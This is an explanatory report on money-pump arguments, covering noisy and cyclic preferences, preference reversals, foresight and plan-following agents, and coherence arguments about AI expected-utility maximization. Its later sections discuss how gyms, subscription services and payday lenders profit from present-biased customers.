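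Other kinds of noise can favor one direction. Birnbaum calculates that if the advisor faced each choice on a different random day, transitive rankings alone would produce a cycle in one direction 29.6% of the time and in the opposite direction only 3.7% of the time. Loomes and Pogrebna give an example of a person who values a P-bet and a D-bet equally on average, but whose choices about the D-bet vary more. When the alternative is a sum of cash somewhat above that average, the person takes the D-bet 27% of the time but the P-bet only 7%. Among 100 such people, 12 or 13 would prefer the D-bet to the cash, the cash to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the D-bet. Only two or three would show the opposite cycle.

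| Chooser | Cycles in one direction | Cycles in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, equal values, new noise for each choice | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Logit, values 2, 1 and 0, new noise for each choice | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| One noisy draw of values for all three choices | 0% | 0% |
| The advisor, on a new random day for each choice | 29.6% | 3.7% |
| Loomes and Pogrebna's two bets and a sum of cash | 12.6% | 2.6% |

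Cycles that run mostly in one direction are therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences, although an adversary can learn from them which way people will trade more readily. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) say only that a person who *systematically* violates transitivity should be open to a money pump, if willing to pay a little for each swap.

### What a fee can still take from a noisy chooser

Suppose an adversary offers to swap the agent's voucher for another of equal value and charges a fee f, measured in noise units. The agent accepts when its noise favors the new voucher by more than the fee, which has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(f)) in the logit model. With no fee, the agent accepts half the offers. A higher fee earns the adversary more per swap but leads to more refusals. The adversary's average income per offer is f/(1 + exp(f)), which is highest at a fee of about 1.28 noise units.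 At that fee, the agent accepts 22% of offers and loses an average of about 0.28 units per offer. These figures are again the report's own calculations, and nobody has tested them in trade.

The adversary can do this without a cycle by swapping A for B and later B for A. Once the agent has accepted both trades, it has its original item and less money. This works even if the two items differ in value. An adversary that knows the difference can add it to the fee when the agent trades up and subtract it when the agent trades down, and will earn the same 0.28 units per offer.

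An agent with a stable preference cycle that is willing to pay 1.28 units for every swap loses 3.84 units over three offers, and the adversary can then start again. The noisy chooser loses 0.84 units on average over the same three offers, and has only about a 1% chance of accepting all three. Over 100 offers, the stable agent loses 128 units and the noisy chooser loses 28 on average. The adversary could also raise its fee until it found the most that the stable agent would pay, whereas a higher fee would earn it less from the noisy chooser.

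A fixed fee can make a noisy chooser almost completely safe from a money pump. If the coffee drinker had no real preference among the cups and a noise unit worth 10 cents, the adversary would earn the most by charging about 13 cents, which would bring in just under 3 cents per offer on average. At the original fee of $1, she would accept about one offer in 22,000.

These figures assume that the noise in each choice is independent and that the agent never gets suspicious. If the noise comes from a mood that lasts an hour, an agent that refuses an offer will refuse it again a minute later. Once it has traded up to the voucher it currently likes best, it won't pay for another trade until its mood changes, so the adversary earns nothing by repeating the offer faster.

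### Paying for a mistake or for a change of taste

Whether the noisy payer has been exploited depends on whether the noise is error or changing taste. If it is error, the two vouchers are really worth the same to the agent, and it gets nothing for the fees it pays. If it is changing taste, the agent accepts a swap only when the other voucher is worth more to it than its current one by more than the fee. At the adversary's most profitable fee of 1.28 units, accepted swaps are worth an average of about 2.41 units to the agent at that moment. On this reading, the agent gains an average of about 1.13 units per trade and has not been exploited.

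The advisor is a clear case of the second kind. If she paid a dollar on Wednesday to move a meeting from the alumni center to the library next door, she would get a shorter walk. She might pay to move the Friday meeting as well, and by the end of the week she would have paid for changes in every direction without being fooled, because she attends each meeting before her location changes. But someone who pays for cup C, then for B, then for A, and drinks none of them gets no benefit from the changes of taste along the way.

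In practice, it can be hard to tell the two kinds of case apart. Tversky describes a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each seems cheap next to the price of the car, and he ends up with a $2,593 car. He may then prefer the plain one again. He may have been inconsistent all along, or he may have changed his mind about the accessories while in the showroom. A single sequence of choices fits both explanations, as it did with Mr. S and his professorships.

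Showing people their own choices side by side can help distinguish error from a change in taste. Tversky cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon in which people who saw their own intransitive choices tended to change them to make them transitive. That suggests error, since a person whose taste had changed would have no reason to correct the earlier answer. This evidence isn't decisive, because people may also change their answers to look rational, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's student admitted he might.

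### How much of preference reversal is noise

Choosing the P-bet but pricing the D-bet higher is much more common than the opposite reversal. This asymmetry doesn't rule out noise as the cause, as Braga explains in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*. Suppose that careless people are equally likely to name any price between zero and a bet's prize. If the P-bet's prize is £8 and the D-bet's is £32, they will price the D-bet higher 87.5% of the time. Those who prefer the P-bet will therefore usually show a reversal, while those who prefer the D-bet rarely will.

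Braga also tried a model in which people make no mistakes but draw a new set of transitive preferences for each decision. Some versions reproduce the lopsided pattern, but only with mixtures of preferences that he finds hard to justify. Those mixtures also don't explain why the two kinds of reversal become equally common in some experiments after practice and feedback.

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, fitted a noise model separately to each of 60 people's decisions. For cash prices, the model predicted the usual reversal in 20.6% of cases and the opposite one in 20.3%. The actual figures were 45.0% and 2.7%. Noise could therefore account for most of the total number of reversals, but not for why nearly all of them went in the usual direction.

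The model did much better when people answered in probabilities. They received a sum of cash and named the chance of winning a fixed prize that would be just as good. The usual reversal appeared in 17.0% of cases and the opposite one in 10.3%, where the model had predicted 22.9% and 9.6%. People's probability answers agreed better with their choices than their cash prices did, but they also contradicted one another more often, so people had not become more rational. Collins and James conclude that the noise is real but that asking for an answer in money adds a separate bias.

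Loomes and Pogrebna separated the two more directly. They had 184 people choose eight times between a D-bet, which gave a 25% chance of £50, and a P-bet, which gave an 80% chance of £12. People also chose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of cash, and how often they took the bet showed what it was worth to them. Only 13 people had values that contradicted most of their choices between the bets, 12 of them in the usual direction. When the same people stated what each bet was worth, 117 showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. Of those 117, 85 valued the D-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay, but chose the P-bet all eight times.

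Noise can't explain a gap of that size in the same people. Their stated values were also fairly consistent, since those who valued one D-bet highly nearly always did the same with another. They seem to have chosen in one fairly steady way and named values in another. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which reveals what people really prefer.

The difference matters, though, to someone trying to run a pump. The average stated value of the D-bet was £18.32, while the average value implied by choices was £6.55. The pump on preference reversals begins by selling people the D-bet at their stated price, but people who are free to refuse the offer are choosing between the bet and the money. When these people chose between the D-bet and £11, they took the bet only 15% of the time. Giving up an offered £11 is not quite the same as paying £11 of one's own money, but most of them would presumably have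 refused to pay £18.

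## How foresight, plans and memory of past trades block a pump

People whose stated values don't match their choices can refuse a bad price, and noisy choosers refuse too often to complete many cycles. Neither protection helps an agent whose preferences are really cyclic and who acts on them every time. Such an agent can still keep its money if it looks ahead, sticks to a plan or remembers what it has already given up.

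### The same offers to four agents

As before, the coffee drinker prefers cup A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A and $10. Suppose the adversary tells her all three offers in advance and promises to leave as soon as she refuses one. Her decision tree has three forks. At the first, she can stop with A and $10 or pay $1 for C. At the second, she can stop with C and $9 or pay $1 for B. At the third, she can stop with B and $8 or pay $1 to get A back, which leaves her with A and $7.

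A naive agent chooses without predicting its own later choices. The simplest kind, which decision theorists call myopic, treats each offer as the only one, so it pays three times. A naive agent may also make a plan, but *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that planning alone doesn't protect it from the pump. Say the coffee drinker plans to stop at C. Once she has C, she reconsiders her remaining options and decides to go on to B. Once she has B, she decides to pay for A.

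A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, working backward from the last choice. The coffee drinker sees that she would pay for A at the third fork. Paying for B at the second fork would therefore leave her with A and $7, and she would rather have C and $9. The first offer is then a choice between C with $9 and A with $10, so she pays a dollar for C and refuses the next offer.

A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it, even when it would choose differently without the plan. If the coffee drinker resolves to stop at C, she turns down the offer of B, although she prefers B to C.

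| Agent | C for A | B for C | A for B | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays | Pays | Pays | A and $7 |
| Naive, planning to stop at C | Pays | Pays | Pays | A and $7 |
| Sophisticated | Pays | Refuses | No offer | C and $9 |
| Resolute, planning to stop at C | Pays | Refuses | No offer | C and $9 |

The sophisticated and resolute agents have only paid for an upgrade, while the other two have gone round the whole cycle.

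### Paying the adversary to go away

Looking ahead protects the coffee drinker here only because the adversary leaves after she refuses an offer. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes a persistent adversary who makes three offers in total and repeats any offer she refuses. In a simple version, the adversary charges $1 only for the swap back to A.

Suppose she has swapped A for C. If she refuses B, the adversary will offer it again as the final offer, and she will take it because nothing comes afterwards. If she accepts B, the final offer will be A for a dollar, and she will take that too. She prefers A with $9 to B with $10, so she accepts B now. Refusing C at the start would also leave her with B in the end, so she accepts that offer too and goes round the whole cycle. A myopic agent accepts the same three offers, so this adversary doesn't need to know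 whether she looks ahead.

The calculation requires her to trust her own judgment in situations she could reach only by making a mistake. If she has just refused an offer she should have accepted, she has some reason to doubt that she will choose well next time. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump that avoids this problem. The coffee drinker has cup A, and the adversary announces three offers.

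1. She can pay $1 to keep A, and the adversary will leave.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge, and the adversary will leave.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge.

She would take C at the third offer. At the second offer, she is therefore effectively choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first offer, she is choosing between A with $9 and B with $10. She prefers A, so she pays the dollar. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she correctly predicts that she wouldn't refuse them all.

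In this pump, the sensible choice always ends the dealings, so she never has to trust herself after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without making a mistake. She would still trust herself to take C there, so she should have taken B one offer earlier, and refusing it was a mistake after all. The same argument, applied one step earlier, shows that refusing to pay the dollar is also a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, have since built a pump that doesn't need this kind of trust. It targets people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, or the reverse.

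Gustafsson shows that extra offers can raise the coffee drinker's upfront payment past $1,000,000 if her preferences stay the same when every option comes with a little more money.

A myopic agent does well in the upfront pump. It refuses to pay for a cup it already has, refuses B because it prefers A, and then takes C, so it ends up with a better cup and all its money. The adversary profits only from an agent that looks three offers ahead and believes the adversary will do exactly what it has announced. An experimenter who ran only the upfront pump could therefore conclude that a myopic agent was safe, even though the simplest pump would have taken its money.

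Looking ahead can also fail to prevent a loss when preferences change. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, imagines Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. The ticket has a 1-in-100 chance of winning £1,000. When Joe is unhappy, he would rather have the ticket than £11, and when he is happy, he would rather have £9 than the ticket. He is unhappy now and is equally likely to be in either mood later. In his present mood, he values buying and keeping the ticket at 2, buying it and selling it back at −1, and not buying it at 0. Buying is therefore worth 0.5 to him on average, so he buys, knowing he has an even chance of selling at a £2 loss.

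Joe has no preference cycle in either mood, and nobody has fooled him. Sugden argues that Joe may value the freedom to buy and sell when he wants to, even though he can see that doing both loses money.

### Refusing because of a plan

A resolute coffee drinker escapes the upfront pump by resolving to refuse all three offers. Gustafsson asks what would make her refuse C at the end, when she prefers it to A and no further offers depend on it. He thinks it would be irrational for her to override that preference, because it already reflects everything she cares about. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she has given up her cyclic preferences, as the money-pump argument was meant to show she should.

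The plan might instead make her unable to accept C, as the ropes held Odysseus to the mast. But then she had the option of binding herself, which the original problem did not include. The argument needs only one possible situation in which she lacks that option or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

She might also care about keeping to her plans, or about not being pumped, for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that what she could have had earlier is a sunk cost, which it is irrational to care about. He acknowledges that this limits what people may rationally want, which a purely formal theory of choice would not do. This is probably his weakest reply, since many people would pay to avoid being taken for a fool, and they aren't obviously wrong to.

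These replies concern whether a resolute agent is rational. A resolute coffee drinker who chooses against her own preferences keeps her dollar whether or not she is rational. Gustafsson says he is defending the arguments, not the pumps as a way to make money. He is therefore untroubled by evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly. If they change their preferences to avoid it, he thinks they have learned the argument's lesson.

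Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that an adversary can exploit a logically competent agent only if the agent decides on the offers one at a time. An agent that chooses among whole packages of offers is safe. Choosing this way is fairly easy when the offers arrive together, since someone looking at two rain tickets can add up the prices before buying either. It is harder when the offers are spread over months, because a person's self-control may not last that long. He concludes only that consistent preferences and beliefs safeguard anyone who wants to take decisions as they come.

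### Cycles without losses, and losses without cycles

In *On money pumps* (2001), Cubitt and Sugden question whether inconsistent choices must be exploitable. They formally define what makes behavior invulnerable to money pumps. An agent could meet this definition by refusing every trade, but they also formulate a requirement of "maximal opportunism", roughly a readiness to take the gains on offer. They show that behavior can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two conditions besides opportunism to show that an agent's choices must follow a single ranking. If they are right, an experimenter who finds a cycle in someone's choices cannot infer that some series of offers would take that person's money.

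An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation by following a rule called self-regulation, which Gustafsson discusses and credits to the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent avoids, where it can, any step that might lead to an outcome it would not have chosen from the full list at the start. The coffee drinker would not choose A with $9 from a list that includes A with $10, so she refuses to pay the adversary to leave. Gustafsson thinks she is still irrational, by the same backward reasoning as before. Ahmed answers that she has still avoided exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether cycles are irrational, but it is the outcome that matters in an experiment on exploitability.

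Gustafsson's assumption that the agent would pay some small fee can also fail. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that a small enough payment might not exist. The adversary could instead charge a dollar with some tiny probability, but it would need a physical device to produce that probability, and there may be a limit to how small a probability any device can produce.

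Critics have also objected that money pumps can catch people with perfectly good preferences. Suppose an adversary makes someone an endless series of offers, each of which gives her more money. Each offer looks worth accepting, and she can refuse any of them and keep her gains so far. But if she accepts every offer, she must give back all her gains and pay a dollar.

Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require her to accept every offer. If it did, she would know this at the start, see that accepting the first offer leads to losing a dollar, and refuse it. He finds it harder to say where she should stop, because any stopping point after the first offer seems arbitrary. He tentatively suggests that she keep what she began with. He concludes that money-pump arguments should treat only exploitation, not failure to take a sure gain, as a sign of irrationality. The puzzle depends on the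 series having no end, so experimenters need not worry about it. If there were 100 offers, she would accept the first 99 and refuse the last.

### Swaps between things an agent cannot rank

So far, the coffee drinker has always had a preference between any two cups, but people often have no preference between two options. Someone choosing between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea may prefer neither without valuing them equally. If she did value them equally, taking $10 off the price of one would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither after the discount, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

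Suppose she has booked the mountain week. An adversary offers to swap it for the sea week, and then offers to give the mountain week back in exchange for the sea week and a $10 fee. She has no preference in either swap, so she may accept both and end up paying $10 for the holiday she already had.

She doesn't have to accept, though. If she tosses a coin each time, she accepts both swaps a quarter of the time, and the adversary earns $2.50 on average. In another quarter of cases, she keeps the sea week and the adversary has only exchanged one holiday for another. But the adversary can raise the fee within the gap without changing her preference, an advantage it lacks with a noisy chooser, who refuses more often as the fee rises.

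Gustafsson thinks her mistake is accepting the first swap. She knows it may leave her with the mountain week and $10 less, and it cannot lead to anything she prefers to the mountain week she has. A cautious agent would refuse it, so Gustafsson constructs a pump that works on cautious agents, again with offers announced in advance.

1. She can pay $10 to keep the mountain week, and the adversary will leave.
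2. If she refuses, she can pay $20 to keep it, and the adversary will leave.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for the sea week at no charge, and the adversary will leave.
4. If she refuses a third time, she can swap it for the sea week and pay $10.

She might accept the fourth offer, since she has no preference either way, so she would take the free sea week at the third to avoid that risk. At the second offer, she would have no preference between the sea week and the mountain week with $20 less, so she might pay the $20. Paying $10 now removes that risk, and refusing cannot get her anything she prefers, so she pays.

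### A rule that needs a memory

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simple defense, which is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. When the holidaymaker swaps the mountain week for the sea week, she turns down the mountain week. The mountain week with a $10 fee is worse, so she refuses it. The rule also blocks the four-offer pump. Once she has refused to pay $10, she will not pay $20, and once she has refused the free sea week, she will not pay $10 for it.

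Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose an agent had turned down X, which it preferred to Y, and the rule therefore forced it to take Z even though it preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. Every remaining option would then be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down X.

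Following the rule can require the coffee drinker to act against her preferences, because they are not transitive. After she swaps A for C, the rule forbids her to take B, since she prefers A to B. This protects her money, but she has to refuse a cup she prefers to the one in her hand.

The rule works only if the agent remembers its past trades. At the second swap, the holidaymaker chooses between the sea week and the mountain week with $10 less. Someone who originally booked the sea week could face the same choice and would lose nothing by accepting. The holidaymaker can tell the two cases apart only by remembering that they gave up the mountain week. A language model that starts each conversation without a record of the last one cannot apply the rule across conversations unless someone supplies that record.

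Gustafsson would say that the lost mountain week is a sunk cost here too. His objection is weaker in this case because the holidaymaker has no preference between the remaining options, so she gives up nothing she wants more by choosing the one that avoids the fee. He grants that such a policy doesn't require her to choose against her preferences, but he thinks she could depart from it without being irrational.

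Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance, and real agents usually don't. A commenter in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online discussion, asks who can know what actions will become available in the far future. Neither Thornley nor Gustafsson treats a loss caused by such ignorance as a sign of faulty preferences.

In ordinary trade, the agent can also follow the rule without knowing what offers will come, as long as refusing an offer lets it keep what it has. If it has followed the rule from the start, its current holding is never worse than anything it has turned down. By transitivity, anything it prefers to that holding can't be worse than those options either, so it can accept any improvement without breaking the rule.

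The rule can forbid every remaining option if the holidaymaker loses what she holds. Suppose the seaside hotel closes, and the travel agent offers her the old mountain week for an extra $10 or an extra $20. The rule forbids both offers because each is worse than the week she gave up. She needs a further rule for such cases, such as taking the better of the remaining options. She will be $10 poorer, but so would someone who had clearly preferred the sea and had the same bad luck.

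### What coherence arguments prove

Thornley proposed his rule as part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some AI safety researchers had argued that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, acting as if they gave every outcome a numerical value and chose the option with the highest average value. Otherwise, they said, the systems would be open to avoidable losses, which a sufficiently advanced system would not accept. Supporters of this argument, known as a coherence argument, often say that mathematical theorems back it up.

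Thornley replies that no theorem establishes the link between expected utility and avoiding losses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including transitivity and completeness (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them), but their theorem doesn't concern losses. The Dutch-book theorems do, but they restrict an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result about choosing actions based on observations, also concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

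*Money-Pump Arguments* tries to fill that gap with an argument for each of the four axioms. Its argument for completeness assumes that an agent should ignore options it can no longer have, and its arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness. Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity only almost a money-pump argument, because the adversary has to accept a tiny chance of giving something up. Even if all the arguments succeed, they show only what rationality requires, and an AI system might be less than fully rational or might avoid losses by following a rule such as Thornley's.

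Money pumps are a stronger argument against cyclic preferences than against preferences with gaps. An agent with cyclic preferences may have to change them or choose against them to avoid losing money to a well-designed pump, while an agent with gaps can avoid the loss by remembering its past trades and following a simple rule.

### How people decide over time

Few experiments have directly tested which of these methods people use. In *Dynamic decision making*, Hey and Panaccione (2011) had people allocate a sum of money in two successive decisions, with a random event in between. They used the allocations to sort people into four types. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and rather few were naive or myopic. In another experiment at the University of York, Hey and a colleague studied both people's decisions and how they valued the decision problems. Most were naive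 or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated.

The two experiments found different proportions of naive people, perhaps because the tasks differed. In both, many people were resolute and a minority were sophisticated. If the same were true of people facing money pumps, the simple pump would fail on many of them because they would keep to a plan, and few would look far enough ahead to pay in the upfront pump. But neither task included an adversary, and dividing a sum in two steps as planned is probably easier than refusing a series of tempting offers.

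People can also be sorted this way only if their preferences would lead them to depart from their own plans. If their preferences are consistent over time, naive, resolute and sophisticated reasoning all lead to the same choices. The difference matters for people with present bias, who put extra weight on the present, because a naive person doesn't expect to abandon the plan and a sophisticated one does.

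## How firms profit from present-biased customers

Someone with present bias can have preferences that are consistent at any one moment but conflict from one day to the next. A firm can profit from this conflict with a contract that lasts long enough for the customer to change their mind.

### Two fees for the same $100

Economists usually describe present bias with two numbers, β (beta) and δ (delta). If a person gets u₀ today, u₁ tomorrow, u₂ the day after and so on, the value of all this to them today is

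u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Ordinary impatience is represented by δ, which shrinks a reward a little for each day of waiting. Present bias is represented by β, which shrinks every reward that doesn't come today by the same proportion. If β is below 1, someone who prefers the later of two rewards may change their mind when the earlier one arrives, which wouldn't happen if β were equal to 1.

Suppose an agent with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1 holds $100 due tomorrow. The adversary offers to swap it for $110 due the day after, then offers the reverse swap tomorrow.

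| When | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Most it will pay to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $50 | $55 | $5, to get the $110 |
| Tomorrow | $100 | $55 | $45, to get the $100 back |

After both swaps, the agent has the $100 it would have had anyway but is up to $50 poorer. An agent with a β of 1 would pay up to $10 for the first swap and nothing for the second.

If the agent foresees the second swap, it refuses the first, even if the first is free, because it would end up tomorrow with $100 minus the $45 fee. That $55 is worth $27.50 to it today, while the $100 it already holds is worth $50. Foresight helps less if the agent starts with the $110. It values the $110 at $55 today, but at only $27.50 if it expects to pay $45 for the swap tomorrow. It would therefore pay up to $27.50 now to make the adversary withdraw tomorrow's offer, much as the far-sighted coffee drinker paid her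 adversary to go away.

Many people are partially naive, which means they know they have present bias but underestimate it. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.5 believes it is 0.8, and that she holds the $110. She expects to value it at $88 tomorrow, when she could swap it for $100 in cash. She agrees to a $15 penalty for swapping because she expects the remaining $85 to be too little to tempt her. But tomorrow the $110 is worth only $55 to her, so she swaps anyway and pays the penalty. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitments can harm people who choose the wrong one, and presents evidence that people frequently do.

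These examples assume people enjoy money on the day it arrives. But someone with savings can spend $100 today no matter when the next payment arrives, so they would be unlikely to pay $45 to get it a day sooner. Firms probably profit more from customers who have no savings, or from effort that people can't move between days as easily as money, such as the effort of canceling a contract or exercising.

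### Contracts for people who misjudge themselves

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, worked out which contracts would earn a firm the most from partially naive customers. If a product's drawbacks come first and its benefits later, as with exercise, the firm should charge less per use than it costs to provide. If the benefits come first, as with spending on a credit card, it should charge more than cost. In both cases, it should make leaving difficult or expensive and charge some of its fees late in the contract.

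Suppose a gym customer expects to go ten times a month but will go only four times. If the gym cuts its price per visit by $1, she thinks she will save $10 a month, so she will accept a flat fee that is $10 higher. The gym loses only $4 in visit charges, so it is $6 better off. It can keep trading lower visit prices for a higher flat fee until visits are free. A credit card customer makes the opposite mistake, expecting to borrow less than he will. He therefore doesn't mind a high interest rate, and the card company can attract him by dropping the annual fee. Automatic renewal works similarly, because customers who expect to cancel on time give little weight to later fees.

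DellaVigna and Malmendier say their predictions match actual contracts in several industries, including credit cards, gambling, mail order and vacation time-sharing. They also find that present bias lowers customers' welfare only if they are naive about it. A sophisticated customer may choose a gym with free visits because she knows she would skip a visit that cost $10.

In *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010), lenders compete for borrowers with present bias. Most naive borrowers get a loan that is cheap if they repay it quickly but carries a large penalty if they delay. They borrow too much, delay and pay the penalty. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that banning large penalties can make borrowers better off.

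A lender can profit even if a borrower is only slightly wrong about her own present bias. Suppose a borrower with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1 must repay either $100 on Friday or a larger sum a month later. When Friday comes, she will delay if the larger sum is less than $200. If she believes her β is 0.8, she expects to delay only if it is less than $125. The lender can therefore set it at $199, and she will sign up expecting to pay $100 but end up paying $199. If she instead believes her β is 0.51, she expects to delay only if the larger sum is less than about $196, so she will make the same mistake at $199.

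This result depends on the borrower facing the same choice every time. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) models repayment as unpredictably harder at some times than at others. In that model, a borrower who is slightly wrong about her β is only slightly wrong about how often she will delay, so she loses little, and borrowers lose a lot only if they make large mistakes that persist.

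### Gym members who stay home

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) analyzes about three years of attendance records for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At two of the clubs, customers could buy a monthly contract that cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically, a membership that cost ten months' fees and expired after a year, or a ten-visit pass for $100.

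The 866 people who chose the monthly contract without a large subsidy from an employer went to the gym an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months. That works out to $17.27 a visit, and 80% of them would have paid less with ten-visit passes. On average, the earliest members to join paid $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than they would have paid with the passes. Members who began with an annual contract lost nothing on average.

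Monthly members were also slow to leave. They had to visit the club or send a note to cancel, and on average they waited 2.31 full months after their last visit before doing so, which cost them $187 in fees. They were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months, although they paid more per month for the right to leave at any time.

Forgetting could explain the late cancellations but not the high price per visit in the first few months. Sales pressure could explain both, and DellaVigna and Malmendier don't rule it out. But 1,566 monthly members joined through a health insurer that told them about a discounted membership and a $6 charge per visit, and they still paid an average of $10.31 a visit.

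There is more direct evidence that customers misjudge their demand. In a survey of 48 people at a shopping mall, gym-goers expected to make 9.5 visits in the next month, whereas members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is rough. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the people in the mall to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass to a $70 membership.

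Naive present bias can explain both the overestimated visits and the late cancellations. Suppose canceling takes $15 worth of effort and saves $1 a day. To a naive person with a β of 0.7, canceling today costs $15, but canceling tomorrow seems to cost only 0.7 × ($15 + $1), or $11.20. She therefore decides to cancel tomorrow, and does the same every day until canceling is unusually easy. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that such a person would delay for over 60 days, about as long as the real members did. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 would take about five days, because she knows that if she waits today, she will be tempted to wait tomorrow too.

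But people would also behave this way if they had no self-control problem and only overestimated how efficient they would be in the future. The gym study is therefore good evidence that people misjudge their own behavior, but weaker evidence that present bias is the reason.

The $187 comes closest to the loss in a money pump. When the member cancels, she is back where she was before she joined, and all she got for those last fees was the option to go to the gym. The $614 is harder to interpret because it compares the fees members actually paid with what the same number of visits would have cost under a contract they didn't choose. DellaVigna and Malmendier think this understates what members could have saved, since people paying by the visit could also have adjusted how often they went. But some members may have needed visits at no extra charge to get themselves to the gym at all, and they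 got some exercise for their money.

### Subscriptions that survive until the card expires

When a bank replaces a payment card, the cardholder usually has to give each subscription service the new details. A subscription that would normally renew automatically then ends if the cardholder does nothing. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used this to study ten large subscription services in the United States, following about 635,000 subscriptions on cards that were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

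A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month around the time their payment cards were replaced. The extra losses don't seem to come from people switching to a different card, because their spending on gas and groceries on the replacement card soon returned to its earlier level.

Einav and colleagues fitted two models to these figures. In the first, subscribers have on average only an 18% chance each month of considering whether to keep the subscription, and otherwise forget about it. This raises the services' revenue by an average of 87% (ranging from 14% to 230%) compared with what it would be if subscribers always paid attention. For the service at the top of that range, inattention extends the average subscription from 3.9 months to 14.2. In the second model, subscribers always pay attention but find it a hassle to act, and revenue rises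 by 120%. Both estimates assume the same people would have subscribed in the first place.

The data can't show which model is right, though Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. Neither model includes present bias, but it could be inflating the costs estimated in the second. Someone who keeps putting off a ten-minute task behaves as if the task were very costly, and some of the estimates are implausibly large.

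Some customers also anticipate this problem. Einav and colleagues describe a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, in which fewer people signed up for a European newspaper if the subscription would renew automatically.

It is also unclear how much these subscribers lose. In a published *Discussion* of the study, Strulov-Shlain points out that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but says it is unclear how bad this is. Someone who stopped watching a streaming service a year before canceling paid a year's fees for nothing, but the card records don't show who was watching. Some of the people who let a subscription lapse presumably still wanted it, since about 20% of all accounts that stopped paying for at least two months came back later.

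### Payday borrowers who know they will be back

A payday loan is a small loan that typically comes due on the borrower's next payday. In the United States, borrowing $100 for two weeks usually costs $15. A borrower who keeps renewing the loan for eight weeks pays $60 in fees and still owes the $100, which looks very much like a money pump.

Allcott and colleagues tested whether payday borrowers expect to borrow again. In early 2019, they surveyed 1,205 customers at 41 branches of a lender in Indiana and checked their answers against a state database of payday loans. On average, borrowers estimated a 70% chance that they would borrow again within eight weeks, and 74% of the control group did. The researchers also asked 103 experts to predict the result. On average, the experts expected borrowers to underestimate the chance by 30 percentage points.

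Borrowers who had taken out no more than three loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were right on average. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people learn because the stakes are high and each loan shows them what they actually do.

The study also measured whether borrowers wanted to change their behavior. Borrowers chose between a sure sum and $100 paid only if they took out no payday loans for eight weeks. Both payments would arrive in about 12 weeks, so neither offered immediate cash. The conditional $100 is equivalent to a sure $100 combined with a $100 charge for borrowing again. If a borrower expects the charge to cut her chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%, it would cost her about $60, based on the average of the two percentages, so the offer should be worth about $40 to her.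 If she values it at more than that, she wants help to stop herself from borrowing.

On average, borrowers valued the offer 30% more than they would have if their preferences had been consistent over time and they hadn't minded risk. They disliked risk, which should have made them value the offer less. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the borrowers' average β was between 0.74 and 0.83, and that they believed it was between 0.76 and 0.87.

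Of these three field studies, this one gives the best evidence of present bias, because it measures both what people expect to do and what they would pay to act differently. It also shows that most borrowers were not naive. They borrow too often by their own long-run standards, but they know roughly what it will cost them, and they can use the $100 while they pay.

It is hard to call payday loan fees a realized loss of the kind a money pump produces. In Allcott and colleagues' model, banning payday loans would make borrowers worse off, while limiting repeat borrowing might help them.

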